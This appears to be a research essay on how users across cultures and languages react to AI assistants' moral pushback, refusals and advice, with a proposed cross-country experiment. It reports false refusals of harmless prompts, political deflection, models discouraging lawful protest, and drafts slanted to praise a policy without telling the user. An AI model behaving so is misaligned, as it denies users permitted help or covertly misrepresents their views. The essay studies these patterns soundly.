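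Some supporters of limits on AI might be among the people most offended by its moral criticism. Suppose a devout man in Jordan wants AI companies to block content that mocks Islam because he wants AI to respect his values. If he then asks for help writing to his daughter about whom she should marry, and the assistant questions his authority over her, it has done something close to what he wanted the companies to prevent. In a poll, he could strongly support restrictions, but in an interview he might complain that the AI he uses is too restrictive.

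These results are therefore better evidence about one kind of refusal than about criticism or reframing. They suggest that people in many countries would find it appropriate for an assistant to decline to produce a deepfake or an insult to religion, but not that people want to hear why the request was wrong.

### Control, connection and offence

In *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (2024), Xiao Ge and colleagues offer a broader theory of why people in different cultures might want different things from AI, based on two ways of thinking about the self. People with an *independent* model see themselves as separate from their surroundings and try to influence them, while people with an *interdependent* model see themselves as connected to their surroundings and expect influence to run both ways. Ge and colleagues predicted that people would apply the same models to AI.

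In one survey, European Americans, African Americans and Chinese people answered questions about their ideal AI. Compared with European Americans, Chinese respondents thought it less important to control AI and more important to connect with it, and they were more likely to prefer AI with the capacity to influence. African Americans' answers resembled those of both other groups, so nationality alone would not have predicted what they wanted.

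If Chinese users are more comfortable with AI that influences people, they might also be more willing to let it question their choices, but the surveys don't establish this. They asked about imagined systems, and influence can range from dimming the lights when an owner looks tired to telling him he is being unfair to his sister. Wanting a connection with an assistant could also make its criticism more hurtful. Ge and colleagues call their evidence preliminary, and whether Chinese users accept pushback more readily still needs to be tested.

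People in different cultures also differ in what they find offensive, which matters because assistants often refuse or object when they detect offensive content. For *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (2024), Aida Davani and colleagues had 4,309 people in 21 countries rate how offensive online comments were. Ratings differed substantially between regions, which the researchers traced partly to how much people cared about two moral concerns, protecting others from harm and preserving purity.

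Companies commonly train safety systems on people's ratings of what is acceptable. If most of the raters come from one culture, an assistant may object to a sentence that its user's neighbours would consider harmless, or help write one that they would find disgusting. In the first case, the user might agree that people should avoid giving offence and dispute only whether the sentence is offensive. The user may then see the pushback as a misunderstanding, while the assistant responds as if the user had done something immoral.

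This evidence is indirect too, since the participants were rating strangers' comments and not an assistant's objections to their own.

### Comparing answers across countries

In all these studies, answers may differ between countries even when people want the same thing, partly because different kinds of people take part. In a 2024 report, the polling company Ipsos treats its samples in countries such as Germany, Japan and the United States as representative of adults under 75. It describes its samples in Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa and several other countries as reflecting the more "connected" part of society, because they are more urban, more educated or more affluent than the population. A comparison of Germany with Indonesia may therefore compare Germans in general with better-off, urban Indonesians.

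Participants in OpenAI's study had to be able to read English, although they could explain their choices in their own language. Someone in Japan or Chile who reads English well enough to compare four chatbot replies has probably seen plenty of American films, websites and arguments. If exposure to English brings people closer to American views, as it partly seemed to among the elderly Mexican Americans asked about medical decisions, the study understated the differences between countries.

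Asking people in their own languages avoids that problem but introduces translation errors. In English, "judgmental" usually means too ready to judge. If a translator replaces it with a word that means "critical", respondents will be answering whether an assistant should avoid criticism, not whether it should avoid being judgmental, and a person could reasonably answer yes to one and no to the other.

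In Anthropic's study, Claude conducted the interviews and classified the answers across 70 languages. If it recognised blunt complaints about flattery more easily than hinted ones, it would miss more concerns about sycophancy among people who tend to hint. This could create an apparent difference between countries where none exists.

People in different countries also use rating scales differently. In 1995, Chuansheng Chen, Shin-ying Lee and Harold Stevenson compared high school students in Japan, Taiwan, Canada and the United States. The Japanese and Taiwanese students chose the middle of the scale more often, and the Americans chose the ends most often, though the differences were small. In a 2006 study of 26 countries, Anne-Wil Harzing found that people gave more middling answers when answering in English and more extreme ones in their own language.

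These habits affect some of the results more than others. OpenAI's rankings are fairly well protected, because anyone who ranks four replies has to put one first, however cautious they are. The ratings from −10 to 10 are less protected. Hitzig and colleagues averaged them to decide how much each criterion counted, so a person who often answers 10 has more influence than one who seldom goes above 4. The Claude interviews would be affected differently, because a talkative person has more chances to mention a concern.

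Political scientists can partly correct for differences in how people understand a survey scale. Gary King and colleagues asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in getting their government to deal with issues that interested them. The Chinese respondents reported having more say than the Mexicans, though Mexico had competitive elections and China did not. King's team also had everyone rate the same short descriptions of imaginary people with different amounts of say. When they used those ratings to adjust for how each respondent understood the scale, the Mexicans ranked higher.

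Before asking people how often an assistant should question their values, a survey could likewise show everyone the five replies to the man who wants his sister to turn down a job and ask how critical each one is. One person might call "One thought before you send it" a lecture, while another might use that word only for the outright refusal. If both say they don't want to be lectured, they are asking for quite different assistants.

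## Cross-country experiments with AI moral advice and disagreement

Experiments avoid some of these problems by giving people in several countries the same advice and recording what they do with it. The experiments closest to value pushback test moral advice from an AI. They show how people in different countries respond to such advice, but they are mostly indirect evidence about pushback because the advice usually concerned an invented dilemma and sometimes agreed with what the person already thought.

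### Less trust, similar influence

The largest of these studies, *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (Claessens and colleagues, 2026), had 6,896 participants in 12 countries and compared two kinds of moral advice. *Utilitarian* advice recommends whatever does the most good overall, counting everyone equally. *Deontological* advice is based on the view that people also have duties and rights, which can rule out an act even if it would do more good.

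Participants generally trusted AI advisers less than human ones, particularly when the advice was utilitarian. Yet they tended to move their own judgements towards the AI's advice, especially when it was deontological. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) add in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* that people changed their judgements about as much after AI advice as after human advice. So trust poorly predicts influence, as it did in the American policy discussions.

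These results combine all 12 countries, so they would look much the same whether people responded alike everywhere or strong responses in some countries offset weak ones in others. On their own, they suggest that an AI's moral influence isn't limited to one country, but not that it is equal across countries.

The study extends an earlier result from *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian and distrust utilitarian moral advisors* (Myers and Everett, 2025). In that paper's first experiment, 1,008 people in the United Kingdom each read two dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several. In one dilemma, people hiding from enemy soldiers could avoid discovery by smothering a crying baby. In another, somebody could redirect poisonous gas away from six patients and into a room with one soldier. Participants judged each dilemma themselves, then read an adviser's judgement.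 Some advisers recommended the sacrifice for the greater good, and others rejected it because killing is wrong. Each participant saw either two human advisers or two AI advisers.

Participants trusted AI advisers less than human ones, were less willing to rely on them for other issues, and would blame somebody more for following an AI's advice. The differences were small. The published test statistics imply that the type of adviser accounted for roughly 4% of the variation between participants in trust, 6% in willingness to rely on the adviser and 1% in blame.

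Participants' agreement with the advice mattered much more, accounting for 17% of the variation in trust in one kind of dilemma and 24% in the other by the same rough calculation. Pushback is disagreement, so on these figures a human who questioned a user's values would lose trust too. An AI might have a further disadvantage, since even people who agreed with its advice expected to disagree with it more in future than with a human adviser.

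The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* summarises all four experiments, which had 2,604 participants. People also trusted advisers less if the advisers put the welfare of many strangers ahead of people closer to home. An assistant would be giving this kind of advice if it told a man to stop supporting his parents because the money would do more good elsewhere.

But most arguments about families don't divide so neatly between the two theories. An assistant appeals to a right when it tells the brother that his sister is an adult and the decision is hers, and to a duty when it reminds somebody that their parents supported them for twenty years. Both objections are deontological, so the finding that deontological advice moves people more doesn't predict which one would persuade users, or in which countries.

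That finding may also have a simpler explanation. In the British experiment, about 70% of participants favoured the utilitarian choice in dilemmas like the one about the gas before they saw any advice, so deontological advice contradicted more people than utilitarian advice did and had more answers it could change. The same could be true of the 12-country study, depending on what its participants thought beforehand.

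*What Should (A)I Do?* (Wolff, 2026), a dissertation at the University of Regensburg, tested whether people change a decision after receiving advice that contradicts it. Participants decided what to do in a dilemma, received advice from an AI or a human, and then decided again. They were much less likely to stick to their first decision when the advice opposed it, especially if they had made a utilitarian choice in a dilemma about sacrificing somebody or any choice in an everyday dilemma. AI and human advice had similar effects, and people who found the advice helpful were more likely to change their decision.

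This is closer to pushback, but people may not hold firm views about an invented dilemma. Being asked the same question twice can also suggest that the first answer was wrong. In the dissertation's four studies, Wolff varied factors such as the difficulty of the dilemma and how close the people in it were to the participant, but not the country.

People can change their minds without being persuaded by the argument. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, studied everyday choices between helping oneself and helping others. Participants rated human advisers as more trustworthy than a language model, but advice from either was equally persuasive. In a later experiment, the model's advice was no more persuasive with good reasons than with none, though absurd reasons may have made it less persuasive. Landes and colleagues worry that people use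 a rule of thumb, accepting advice that "seems good enough".

If this holds in other countries, rewriting an assistant's moral arguments for each culture might affect how many users take offence more than how many change their minds. In the American experiments on refusals, a refusal also seemed more appropriate when it came with a reason. But the people in the studies by Landes and colleagues had little at stake, and someone about to write to his sister might examine the reasons more closely.

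He would probably also compare the assistant's opinion with his family's. In *Who Gets More Trust—AI or Humans, and Why?*, Zhang, Jing and Gu (2026) found that people in both China and the United States trusted AI less than people close to them but more than distant people. So in either country, an assistant that contradicted a user's parents would be contradicting people the user probably trusts more. But the study compared trust in general and didn't test what happens when an AI and a relative disagree.

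### A chatbot that presents both sides

*AI as a deliberative partner fosters intercultural empathy for Americans but fails* (Villanueva, Bobinac and colleagues, 2025) came closer to varying both country and disagreement. In the study, 316 people in the United States and 289 in Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Nicaragua talked with a chatbot based on Meta's Llama model about contested issues such as abortion, the death penalty or genetically modified food. Each conversation lasted 10 to 15 rounds and was in the participant's native language.

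The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three chatbots. Two were *deliberative*, meaning they presented arguments that different groups within a country make for and against a position. One represented the participant's own country and the other a different country. The third, used for comparison, stubbornly defended one side and offered no cultural background.

During the conversation, participants rated each reply with an emoji. Afterwards they tagged some replies with labels such as "respectful", "disrespectful" or "culturally unknowledgeable". Both before and after the conversation, they also answered questions about their *intercultural empathy*, roughly how well they understand and feel for people from other cultures.

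Villanueva and colleagues conclude that deliberative conversations increased empathy among Americans but not among Latin Americans. They base this on a *mediation analysis*, which estimates how much of an effect passes through something in between, in this case how much people liked the conversation:

indirect effect = a × b

The indirect effect is *a* × *b*, where *a* is how much more people liked the deliberative chatbot than the stubborn one, and *b* is how much their empathy rose with each extra unit of liking. Among Americans who talked to the chatbot representing another country, the indirect effect was 0.038 through positive emojis (uncertainty range 0.003 to 0.073) and 0.053 through satisfaction with the chatbot. Among Latin Americans, it was 0.013 through emojis (−0.010 to 0.036) and −0.001 through satisfaction, and neither was distinguishable from zero.

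This is weaker evidence than the conclusion suggests. Random assignment makes *a* trustworthy, because the groups differed only in which chatbot they got. But enjoyment of the conversation wasn't randomly assigned, so *b* may reflect other differences between participants. For example, people who are curious about other cultures might both enjoy the conversation more and score higher on empathy.

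The two regions may also differ less than they appear. A result that is significant in one group but not the other doesn't show that the groups differ. For the path through emojis, the gap between the regions is 0.025, and the published standard errors imply an uncertainty range of about −0.02 to 0.07, which includes zero. The gap for satisfaction looks better supported, but misprints in the published ranges make it hard to check.

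The tags are more relevant to pushback because they record whether a reply seemed appropriate. Americans were less likely to call the deliberative chatbot "disrespectful" than the stubborn one. Latin Americans used that tag more than Americans did, whichever chatbot they had (coefficient 0.95, p = 0.043). If the coefficient is in log-odds, as is usual for yes-or-no outcomes, Latin Americans had about 2.6 times the odds of using the tag, though the data are compatible with anything from barely higher odds to about 6.5 times the odds.

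Villanueva and colleagues attribute the difference to a cultural mismatch. They estimate that only about 5% of the text used to train language models is in languages other than English, and they argue that telling a chatbot to represent Brazil can't give it knowledge it lacks. Latin Americans were more likely than Americans to say its replies lacked cultural knowledge. One Brazilian compared a reply about GM food to an essay for the national school exam. A Colombian wanted more about farmers' incomes and their access to foreign markets.

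The experiment can't establish this explanation, because the researchers varied the country the chatbot was told to represent, not the chatbot's knowledge. Language also changed with region, so Llama may write worse Spanish and Portuguese than English, or the translated word for "disrespectful" may cover milder faults. The Colombian's complaint that an answer was shallow may not be about culture either, since an American farmer might have made the same complaint.

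The reported effect on Americans' empathy counts against the simplest version of the explanation, because it came from the chatbot that represented another country. The Americans didn't need a match with their own culture to benefit. Perhaps they couldn't spot mistakes about Mexico that a Mexican would have noticed. Researchers could test this by giving the chatbot background written by local people, keeping the language and arguments otherwise unchanged, and seeing whether the negative tags became rarer.

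The stubborn chatbot is also an imperfect example of pushback. It disagreed only with people who took the other side, and it differed from the deliberative chatbots in how much background it gave as well as how firmly it argued.

Still, the study suggests that pushback can fail for a reason that has little to do with tone. Suppose an assistant tells a man in Nicaragua that a care home might free his sister to take the job. If his parents could never afford one, he may feel that the assistant has judged his family without knowing how people there live, however gently it worded the suggestion.

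### Responsibility in India and the OECD

*From OECD to India* (Agrawal, 2023) summarises an experiment on who people trust, follow and hold responsible when lives are at stake. It compared 302 people in India with 351 in OECD countries, which are mostly rich. Each participant completed two simulated military or rescue missions, one with advice from a human expert and the other with advice from an AI. In each mission, they had 30 seconds to choose among three options after receiving the advice.

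The choices involved a conflict between values. For example, one option might be certain to save one person, while another had an even chance of saving four. The second would save more people on average but might save nobody. The experts recommended each kind of option equally often.

The Indian participants put more trust in the human expert's abilities, and the OECD participants put more in the AI's. This was the clearest difference in trust between the two groups, though the differences were small. Neither group followed one kind of expert much more than the other, so here too people's behaviour did not match their trust.

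The groups differed more over responsibility. Both held themselves highly responsible for the outcome, but the Indian participants also held the AI, its programmer and the company that sold it highly responsible, while the OECD participants were fairly unwilling to blame any of the three. Agrawal suggests the Indian participants may have seen the AI as part of a group that shares responsibility, but notes there is too little earlier research in India to judge whether this is plausible.

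This could affect pushback in opposite ways. A user who holds the company responsible for what happens might accept that it has some right to object, much as people accept caution from a doctor who could be sued. Or the user might be angrier about unwelcome criticism because there is a company to blame. The experiment doesn't show which is more likely, since participants saw the advice before they chose anything and the expert never told them that their choice was wrong.

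The researchers also recruited the two groups from different websites, Prolific for the OECD countries and Mechanical Turk for India. People on one site may be more experienced with AI, or more careful, than people on the other. Because the OECD includes countries as different as Mexico, Japan and the United States, its average doesn't describe any particular culture.

Similar levels of trust can also have different causes. Everett and colleagues describe another comparison in which people in India and the United States trusted algorithms about equally. Americans trusted them less if they felt that algorithms overlook what is distinctive about a person, while Indians' trust depended on their familiarity with the algorithm. An assistant that began its criticism with "Your situation is unusual, but" might therefore reassure an American more than an Indian.

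### An experiment that would test it

None of these experiments gave people in several countries the same objection to one of their own values. A new experiment could do so by adapting the requests about the sister and the parents.

The experiment would run in the United States, Germany, India, Japan, Mexico and Nigeria, with one polling company recruiting all participants in the same way. Researchers usually class India and Japan as collectivist, but their norms about giving advice seem to differ. If the results from those two countries differ from each other as much as from the American results, individualism can't be the main explanation. Half the Indian participants would use English and half Hindi, to help separate the effects of language and country.

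Each participant would first say whether they would send a message like the one to the sister, and whether they would send one like the one to the parents. The researchers would then randomly assign each participant one of the two requests and one of five replies: comply, comply with a comment, reframe, criticise or refuse. The main analysis would include only people who said they would send a message like the one assigned. Otherwise, someone who disapproved of the message might welcome the criticism because the assistant had taken their side.

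The replies to each request would have to match in length and warmth, so that the results reflect the objection rather than its style. PsyPost's *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* describes an experiment in China that varied both a chatbot's conversational style and the moral theory behind its advice. No single conversational cue guaranteed trust, which is a reason to test style and content separately elsewhere too.

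Participants would rate how appropriate the reply was and how much they trusted the assistant on seven-point scales. They would also choose between the same assistant and a different one for a second task, to measure their willingness to keep using it. Finally, they would edit the message and say again whether they would send it, to show whether they had changed their minds.

**The interaction term.** For two countries and two of the replies, the analysis could be as simple as this:

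rating = b₀ + b₁ × criticism + b₂ × India + b₃ × (criticism × India) + error

*Criticism* is 1 if the assistant criticised the request and 0 if it complied. *India* is 1 for Indian participants and 0 for Americans. So b₁ is the effect of criticism in the United States, and b₂ is how much Indian ratings differ from American ones when the assistant complies. The interaction term, b₃, is how much the effect of criticism differs between the two countries.

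Suppose Americans rate compliance 6 and criticism 4, while Indians rate them 5.5 and 4.5. Criticism lowers the rating by two points in the United States and by one in India, so b₃ is 1. The criticism ratings alone differ by half a point, and part of that could come from how people in each country use the scale. The interaction removes a general habit of giving high or low marks, but not a habit of avoiding the ends of the scale, which shrinks every gap. The choice of assistant and the edited message would therefore be important checks.

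Both requests are needed because cultural differences could cancel out. The table uses invented numbers for how far criticism lowers a reply's rating.

| | Message to the sister | Message to the parents | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | −1 | −3 | −2 |
| India | −3 | −1 | −2 |

Criticism lowers the assistant's score by an average of two points in both countries, so b₃ would be zero. But these Americans mind much more when the assistant defends duty to parents, and these Indians mind much more when it defends the sister's freedom. A company that looked only at b₃ might miss this and conclude that culture makes no difference. A three-way interaction between criticism, country and request would reveal it. If that interaction were large while b₃ stayed near zero, people in the two countries would be equally open to pushback on average, but on different values.

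Such an experiment would be large but feasible. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, about 141 people for each combination of country, request and reply would give an 80% chance of detecting a b₃ of half a point between two countries, or a further interaction of one point. The total would be about 8,500 people, not many more than in the 12-country study. However, the researchers would have to screen more people to find enough who would send the message.

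An experiment in six countries could show that acceptance varies between them, but it could hardly show why. Any two countries differ in income, religion, family law and experience with AI as well as in individualism, and six data points can't separate so many causes. To find out whether individualism or norms about advice explained the variation, researchers would need dozens of countries, as in the 57-country survey on norm violations. They could start by asking participants within each country how strongly they believe in duty to parents. If people with equally strong beliefs reacted alike in Nigeria and Germany, an assistant would learn little from a user's nationality that it couldn't learn from what the user said.

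## How assistants' pushback varies with the language of the conversation

The six-country experiment would fix the assistant's replies in advance, so that people in different countries react to the same objection. In everyday conversations, the replies may differ with the language. If one brother asks for the message to his sister in Hindi and another asks in English, the same assistant might encourage the first and criticise the second. Researchers have measured how refusals, advice and moral verdicts change with language, but few have measured objections to a user's own values. Most of the evidence on such objections is therefore indirect, and none of it records whether users accepted the replies.

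### Why the same model answers differently

Language models train on far more text in some languages than in others. Anthropic suggests that training a model to express consistent values may work better in languages with plenty of data. The kind of text could matter too. If the text in one language came mostly from business documents, a model might take a businesslike tone in that language and a friendlier one in another.

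Governments can influence the text that models learn from. Fortune (2026) reports on a *Nature* study that found several Claude and GPT models could reproduce distinctive phrases from Chinese state-coordinated media, at rates from 3% to nearly 10%. A model that learned official accounts of Chinese politics mostly from Chinese text might repeat them more readily to users who write in Chinese.

Companies adjust their models using people's ratings of the answers. Baluta (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Response Consistency in Large Language Models*, notes that these ratings come predominantly from English speakers, so a model may learn when to object in English but do so inconsistently in other languages. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, given neutral prompts about different social groups, refused 169 times in English and never in Swahili. More than 60% of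 the refusals involved race or ethnicity. The paper attributes the refusals to particular English wordings rather than their meaning, though the researchers couldn't inspect the mechanism. Google's Gemini refused none of the prompts in either language.

Languages also have their own habits of politeness. Hindi has three words for "you", which express different degrees of respect or closeness, so a model has to choose one before it can tell a user he is being unfair. A model that writes natural Hindi might soften its criticism because the people who wrote its training text softened theirs.

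These differences may be smaller if a model reasons in English before answering in the user's language. When the journalist Kelsey Piper questioned Claude Sonnet 4.5 in other languages, she noticed that it reasoned in English and then translated its answer. In *Do AIs think differently in different languages?* (Piper, 2025), she suggests that this could explain why the answers she got were so similar. If so, a model could form the same objection whatever the language, and language would mainly affect the wording.

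### Claude's values in twenty languages

For its July 2026 study of the values Claude expresses, Anthropic reduced the 3,307 values from *Values in the Wild* to 339 by grouping similar ones by hand. It then sampled 309,815 conversations in which users had given Claude a subjective task. The sample was split evenly across three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and the 20 most common languages on Claude.ai, with roughly 5,000 conversations for each pairing of model and language. The conversations came from two weeks in May 2026, according to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*.

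Sonnet 4.6 read each conversation and marked each of the 339 values as present or absent in Claude's replies. It also recorded the task, the topic and the values the user expressed, which the researchers controlled for statistically. Without these controls, Claude might have looked warmer in Hindi only because more people writing in Hindi wanted encouragement before an exam.

Finally, the researchers looked for values that tend to appear together. Warm replies are often encouraging too, and less often rigorous, so a single axis from warmth to rigor can summarise many separate labels. They found four such axes.

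| Axis | Typical values at the first end | Typical values at the second end | Languages nearest the first end | Languages nearest the second end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deference to caution | Accommodation, respect for preferences | Responsible guidance, harm reduction | Arabic | English |
| Warmth to rigor | Positive framing, encouragement | Accuracy, transparency | Hindi, Arabic | English, Russian |
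| Depth to brevity | Nuance, critical thinking | Brevity, compliance | English | Arabic |
| Candor to execution | Honesty, intellectual humility | Results, optimisation | Dutch | Indonesian |

Together the four axes capture 15% of the variation that remained after the controls. They don't describe the other 85%, some of which could be differences in pushback.

None of the axes measures whether Claude objected to a user's values. A reply could be cautious because it warned about interest rates, or rigorous because it corrected a date. Two of the axes are still relevant. Rigor in English and Russian included challenging assumptions and asking for evidence, while warmth in Hindi and Arabic included affirming people's ideas, so the brother who writes in Russian might be more likely to be asked, "Why does duty require this?" The axis from deference to caution is probably closer to value pushback,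 because it contrasts accommodating what users want with guarding against harm, but it was one of the two axes that varied least between languages.

Anthropic calls the differences between models small relative to the variation between conversations. On the deference axis, Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.14 standard deviations towards deference and Opus 4.7 averaged 0.24 towards caution. If conversations are spread along the axis in roughly a bell curve, a random Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a random Sonnet 4.6 conversation about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the models were identical.

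The article describes the differences between languages by rank and shows their size in a chart. Rank alone is not very informative, because with about 15,500 conversations per language, a gap of 0.03 standard deviations between two languages would be statistically detectable but too small for any user to notice. But Anthropic thinks the differences could matter in practice. It gives the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and come away with different impressions of how good the plan is.

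Even with the controls, people who write in Arabic may differ from people who write in English in age, profession or tone, and Claude may be responding to those differences. The labels could also be biased, since one of the three models under study assigned them. The Decoder reports that Anthropic tested the labelling on 800 conversations translated into eight languages but could not fully rule out that language affected the labels.

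### Ten dilemmas for ten countries

Experiments can avoid differences between users by sending the same request in several languages. For *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) wrote ten personal dilemmas, each ending "What should I do?" In one, an eldest child has a career opportunity abroad, but their ageing parents need regular support and the community says it is the child's duty to stay. Others concern arranged marriage, a husband who wants his wife to give up work, and a doctor who dismisses a patient's doubts.

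Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered every dilemma in three versions for each of nine countries: in the local language, in the local language with a sentence such as "I am from India", and in English with that sentence. For the United States, they answered in English without such a sentence. This produced 840 responses, with no refusals. Two other AI models scored the advice from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist).

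The cleanest test of language compares the two versions that name the country, because only the language differs.

| Model | Change in score when the request was in the local language | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.144 (more collectivist) | 0.017 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.139 (more individualist) | 0.034 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.094 (more individualist) | 0.097 |

These changes are small, at most about 4% of the scale's range. They are also uncertain. A standard correction for testing three models would require a p-value below about 0.0167, and Claude's is slightly above that. GPT-5.4's change was two-thirds the size of Gemini's, so the two models may not really differ, although Jeripity Venkata describes GPT-5.4 as indifferent to language.

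Claude and Gemini moved in opposite directions, and this result is harder to dismiss. If the AI judges simply rated Hindi or Korean advice as more collectivist than English advice, both models should have moved the same way. Machine translation should also have affected both, since they received the same translated dilemmas. So assistants may not generally become more respectful of family duty in the languages of collectivist countries.

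Naming the country seemed to have a larger effect than changing the language, making the advice from all three models more collectivist. But the baseline for that comparison was only ten American responses per model, and for Claude the uncertainty range includes no effect. *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* (Pourdavood, 2026) found that adding cultural context to requests for advice barely shifted Claude's answers.

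**The comparison with surveys.** To judge whether the advice suited each country, Jeripity Venkata matched every dilemma with a question from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about religion, family and politics. He converted each country's average answer to the same five-point scale and subtracted it from the advice score:

gap = advice score − survey score

The gap is the advice's score minus the survey answer's score, so advice that scores 4 against a survey answer of 2.5 is 1.5 points more individualist than the population. The gap averaged +0.76 across all responses and was largest in Nigeria, at +1.85. Japan was the exception, with advice less individualist than the population (−0.43), which Jeripity Venkata takes as a sign that models rely on an outdated picture of Japan as a group-minded society.

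These country results may be unreliable. The audit gives Japan a survey score of 5.00 on four of the ten dilemmas, which under its stated method would require every Japanese respondent to have chosen the most individualist answer. Advice can't score above 5 either, so Japan's gap on those four dilemmas could only be zero or negative, whatever the models recommended. The audit also labels its divorce question Q45, but *Multilingual Large Language Models and cultural diversity* (Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli, 2026) lists divorce as Q185. The Japanese exception may therefore reflect a mistake in the survey scores. The language comparison doesn't use those scores, so this problem doesn't affect it.

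The advice did lean individualist. One of the AI judges scored it about 4.6 out of 5 for emphasising personal autonomy, a score that doesn't depend on the survey either. But people who ask "What should I do?" haven't necessarily decided what matters most. Telling the eldest child to take the job is pushback if they believe they ought to stay, but it supports them if they were hoping for permission to go.

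### Moral verdicts in translation

Vicario and colleagues put 13 questions from the survey directly to GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The questions were about whether actions such as divorce, tax cheating or political violence can be justified, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). The researchers asked them in the languages used to survey people in each country, repeated each question ten times, and compared the model's average answers with people's.

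The model's judgements varied with language, but this didn't make them match the views of each language's speakers. They were closest to public opinion in English-speaking and Western European countries. The differences between those countries and the rest of the world were smaller in the model's answers than in public opinion, mainly on personal matters such as homosexuality, abortion and divorce, where its answers in all languages clustered around the range found in Western countries. It was stricter on cheating and bribery than people almost everywhere.

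Some of the sameness comes from the method. The model had one set of answers for each language, so Egypt and Lebanon, where the surveys used only Arabic, received identical scores however much their people disagree. But this can't explain why answers in Arabic and English were also closer together than the views of Egyptians and Americans. Ratings from 1 to 10 are also limited evidence of how a model responds in conversation. A model that rates divorce as justifiable might not express that view to a user who is determined to save a marriage.

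Judging a particular person's behavior resembles criticism. *Human-AI Moral Judgment Congruence on Real-World Scenarios* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2025) tested five models on 847 personal conflicts, in English and in Chinese translation, from a Reddit forum where readers judge whether the writer behaved badly. When the forum had blamed the writer, the Chinese models DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3 condemned the writer less often in Chinese than in English, with rates falling by more than 20%. Claude 4.0 Sonnet's rate was stable across the two languages.

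DeepSeek R1 had also translated the posts and might have made people's behaviour sound better, but that is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since Claude's judgements hardly changed when it was given the same translations. If the difference carries over to ordinary use, the brother could hear from DeepSeek in English, but not in Chinese, that he is treating his sister unfairly. However, the models in the experiment were told to act as impartial evaluators, and an assistant talking to the brother himself might be less frank in both languages.

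Piper's test provides some of the few direct observations of value pushback across languages. She paid people to translate 15 questions into French, Spanish, Arabic, Hindi and Chinese, and asked ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek each question three times per language. In one question, a parent whose son had said he was gay didn't "believe in that" and wanted to know how to answer him. In every language, ChatGPT advised against judging the son, urged the parent to reconsider their views and recommended gay-friendly resources.

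When a user who wanted to attend a protest against new labour laws asked in English how to answer a worried sister, DeepSeek helped the user reassure her. In Chinese it also helped, but it reliably tried to talk the user out of going and suggested lawful petitions or contacting representatives instead. In Chinese, ChatGPT gave advice on protesting without discouraging it, so the language alone doesn't explain DeepSeek's response.

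Piper collected only three answers per question, so she could easily have missed modest differences. Her results are also compatible with Anthropic's, because an assistant could urge the parent to reconsider in both Hindi and Russian but open with affection in one language and a list of evidence in the other. A researcher who recorded only whether the assistant objected would count these as the same reply, but in the American experiments on wording, the assistant's phrasing changed people's reactions considerably.

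### Refusals, deflections and favourable drafts

Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, most of them from 2023. In Chinese, the models developed in China refused between 10% and 60% of the time, and the others refused less than 3% of the time. Refusals were generally more common in Chinese than in English, but this gap was much smaller than the gap between the models developed in China and the others.

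Chinese regulations require companies to restrict politically sensitive content, so many of these refusals are probably closer to the legal omissions described earlier than to objections to a user's values, though a user may be unable to tell the difference. When asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, one Chinese model replied that no official information identified him as a democracy activist and added that everybody should obey the law. Someone who admires Wei could reasonably take that as a rebuke.

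In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested ten models and found that when they didn't comply with a request, they were more likely to deflect in Chinese, steering away from the request without openly declining it. Counting refusals misses these replies, which is one reason Liu and colleagues consider refusal rates alone an incomplete measure of political control. In separate tests, Chinese models refused requests about China more often than otherwise identical requests about a foreign or fictional place. They also tended to resist requests to organise people, even in peaceful support of the government.

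Language can also change what an assistant writes when it does help. In *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, Lim and Röttger (2026) asked four models for help with letters, reports, stories and other texts about 60 political issues. The table shows the results for issues concerning China.

| Model | Refused in English | Refused in Chinese | Wholly favourable text in English | Wholly favourable text in Chinese |
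| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.4% | 0.9% | 6.0% | 22.1% |
| Llama-3.3 | 1.5% | 1.6% | 7.0% | 16.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.5% | 3.7% | 10.9% | 30.2% |
| Qwen-3 | 1.7% | 5.3% | 6.3% | 29.5% |

Refusal rates differed between languages by a few percentage points at most, but wholly favourable texts were two to five times as common in Chinese. This happened with the American models too. A person who writes in Chinese and dislikes a policy might therefore receive a draft that praises it, without being told that it contradicts their view.

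Outside politics, no simple rule predicts which languages get more refusals. GPT-5.2 refused less in Swahili, a language with little training data, but *HealMed* (2026) found the reverse for GPT-4o on medical questions. It refused 1.5% of them in Swahili, 2% in Zulu and none in English. Newer models almost never refused in any of the study's nine languages. In *IndicSafe* (2026), a study of South Asian languages, one small model from the French company Mistral refused 61.6% of harmless prompts in Punjabi, while GPT-4o and Grok 3 had the lowest refusal rates. Piper found that requests models sometimes refused in English usually got through in Hindi, Arabic and Chinese, but were also refused in French and, less often, Spanish.

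How often models refuse also depends on the subject of the text. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) examined requests to remove the hostility from hateful text, which models sometimes refuse because they mistake the request for hate speech. In French, German, Spanish, Chinese and Korean, models made this mistake most often with text about political ideologies. In Chinese, they also made it often with text about social class and sexual orientation, but relatively seldom with text about religion. An average for each language would hide these patterns, and a devout user and a political activist writing in the same language could have quite different experiences.

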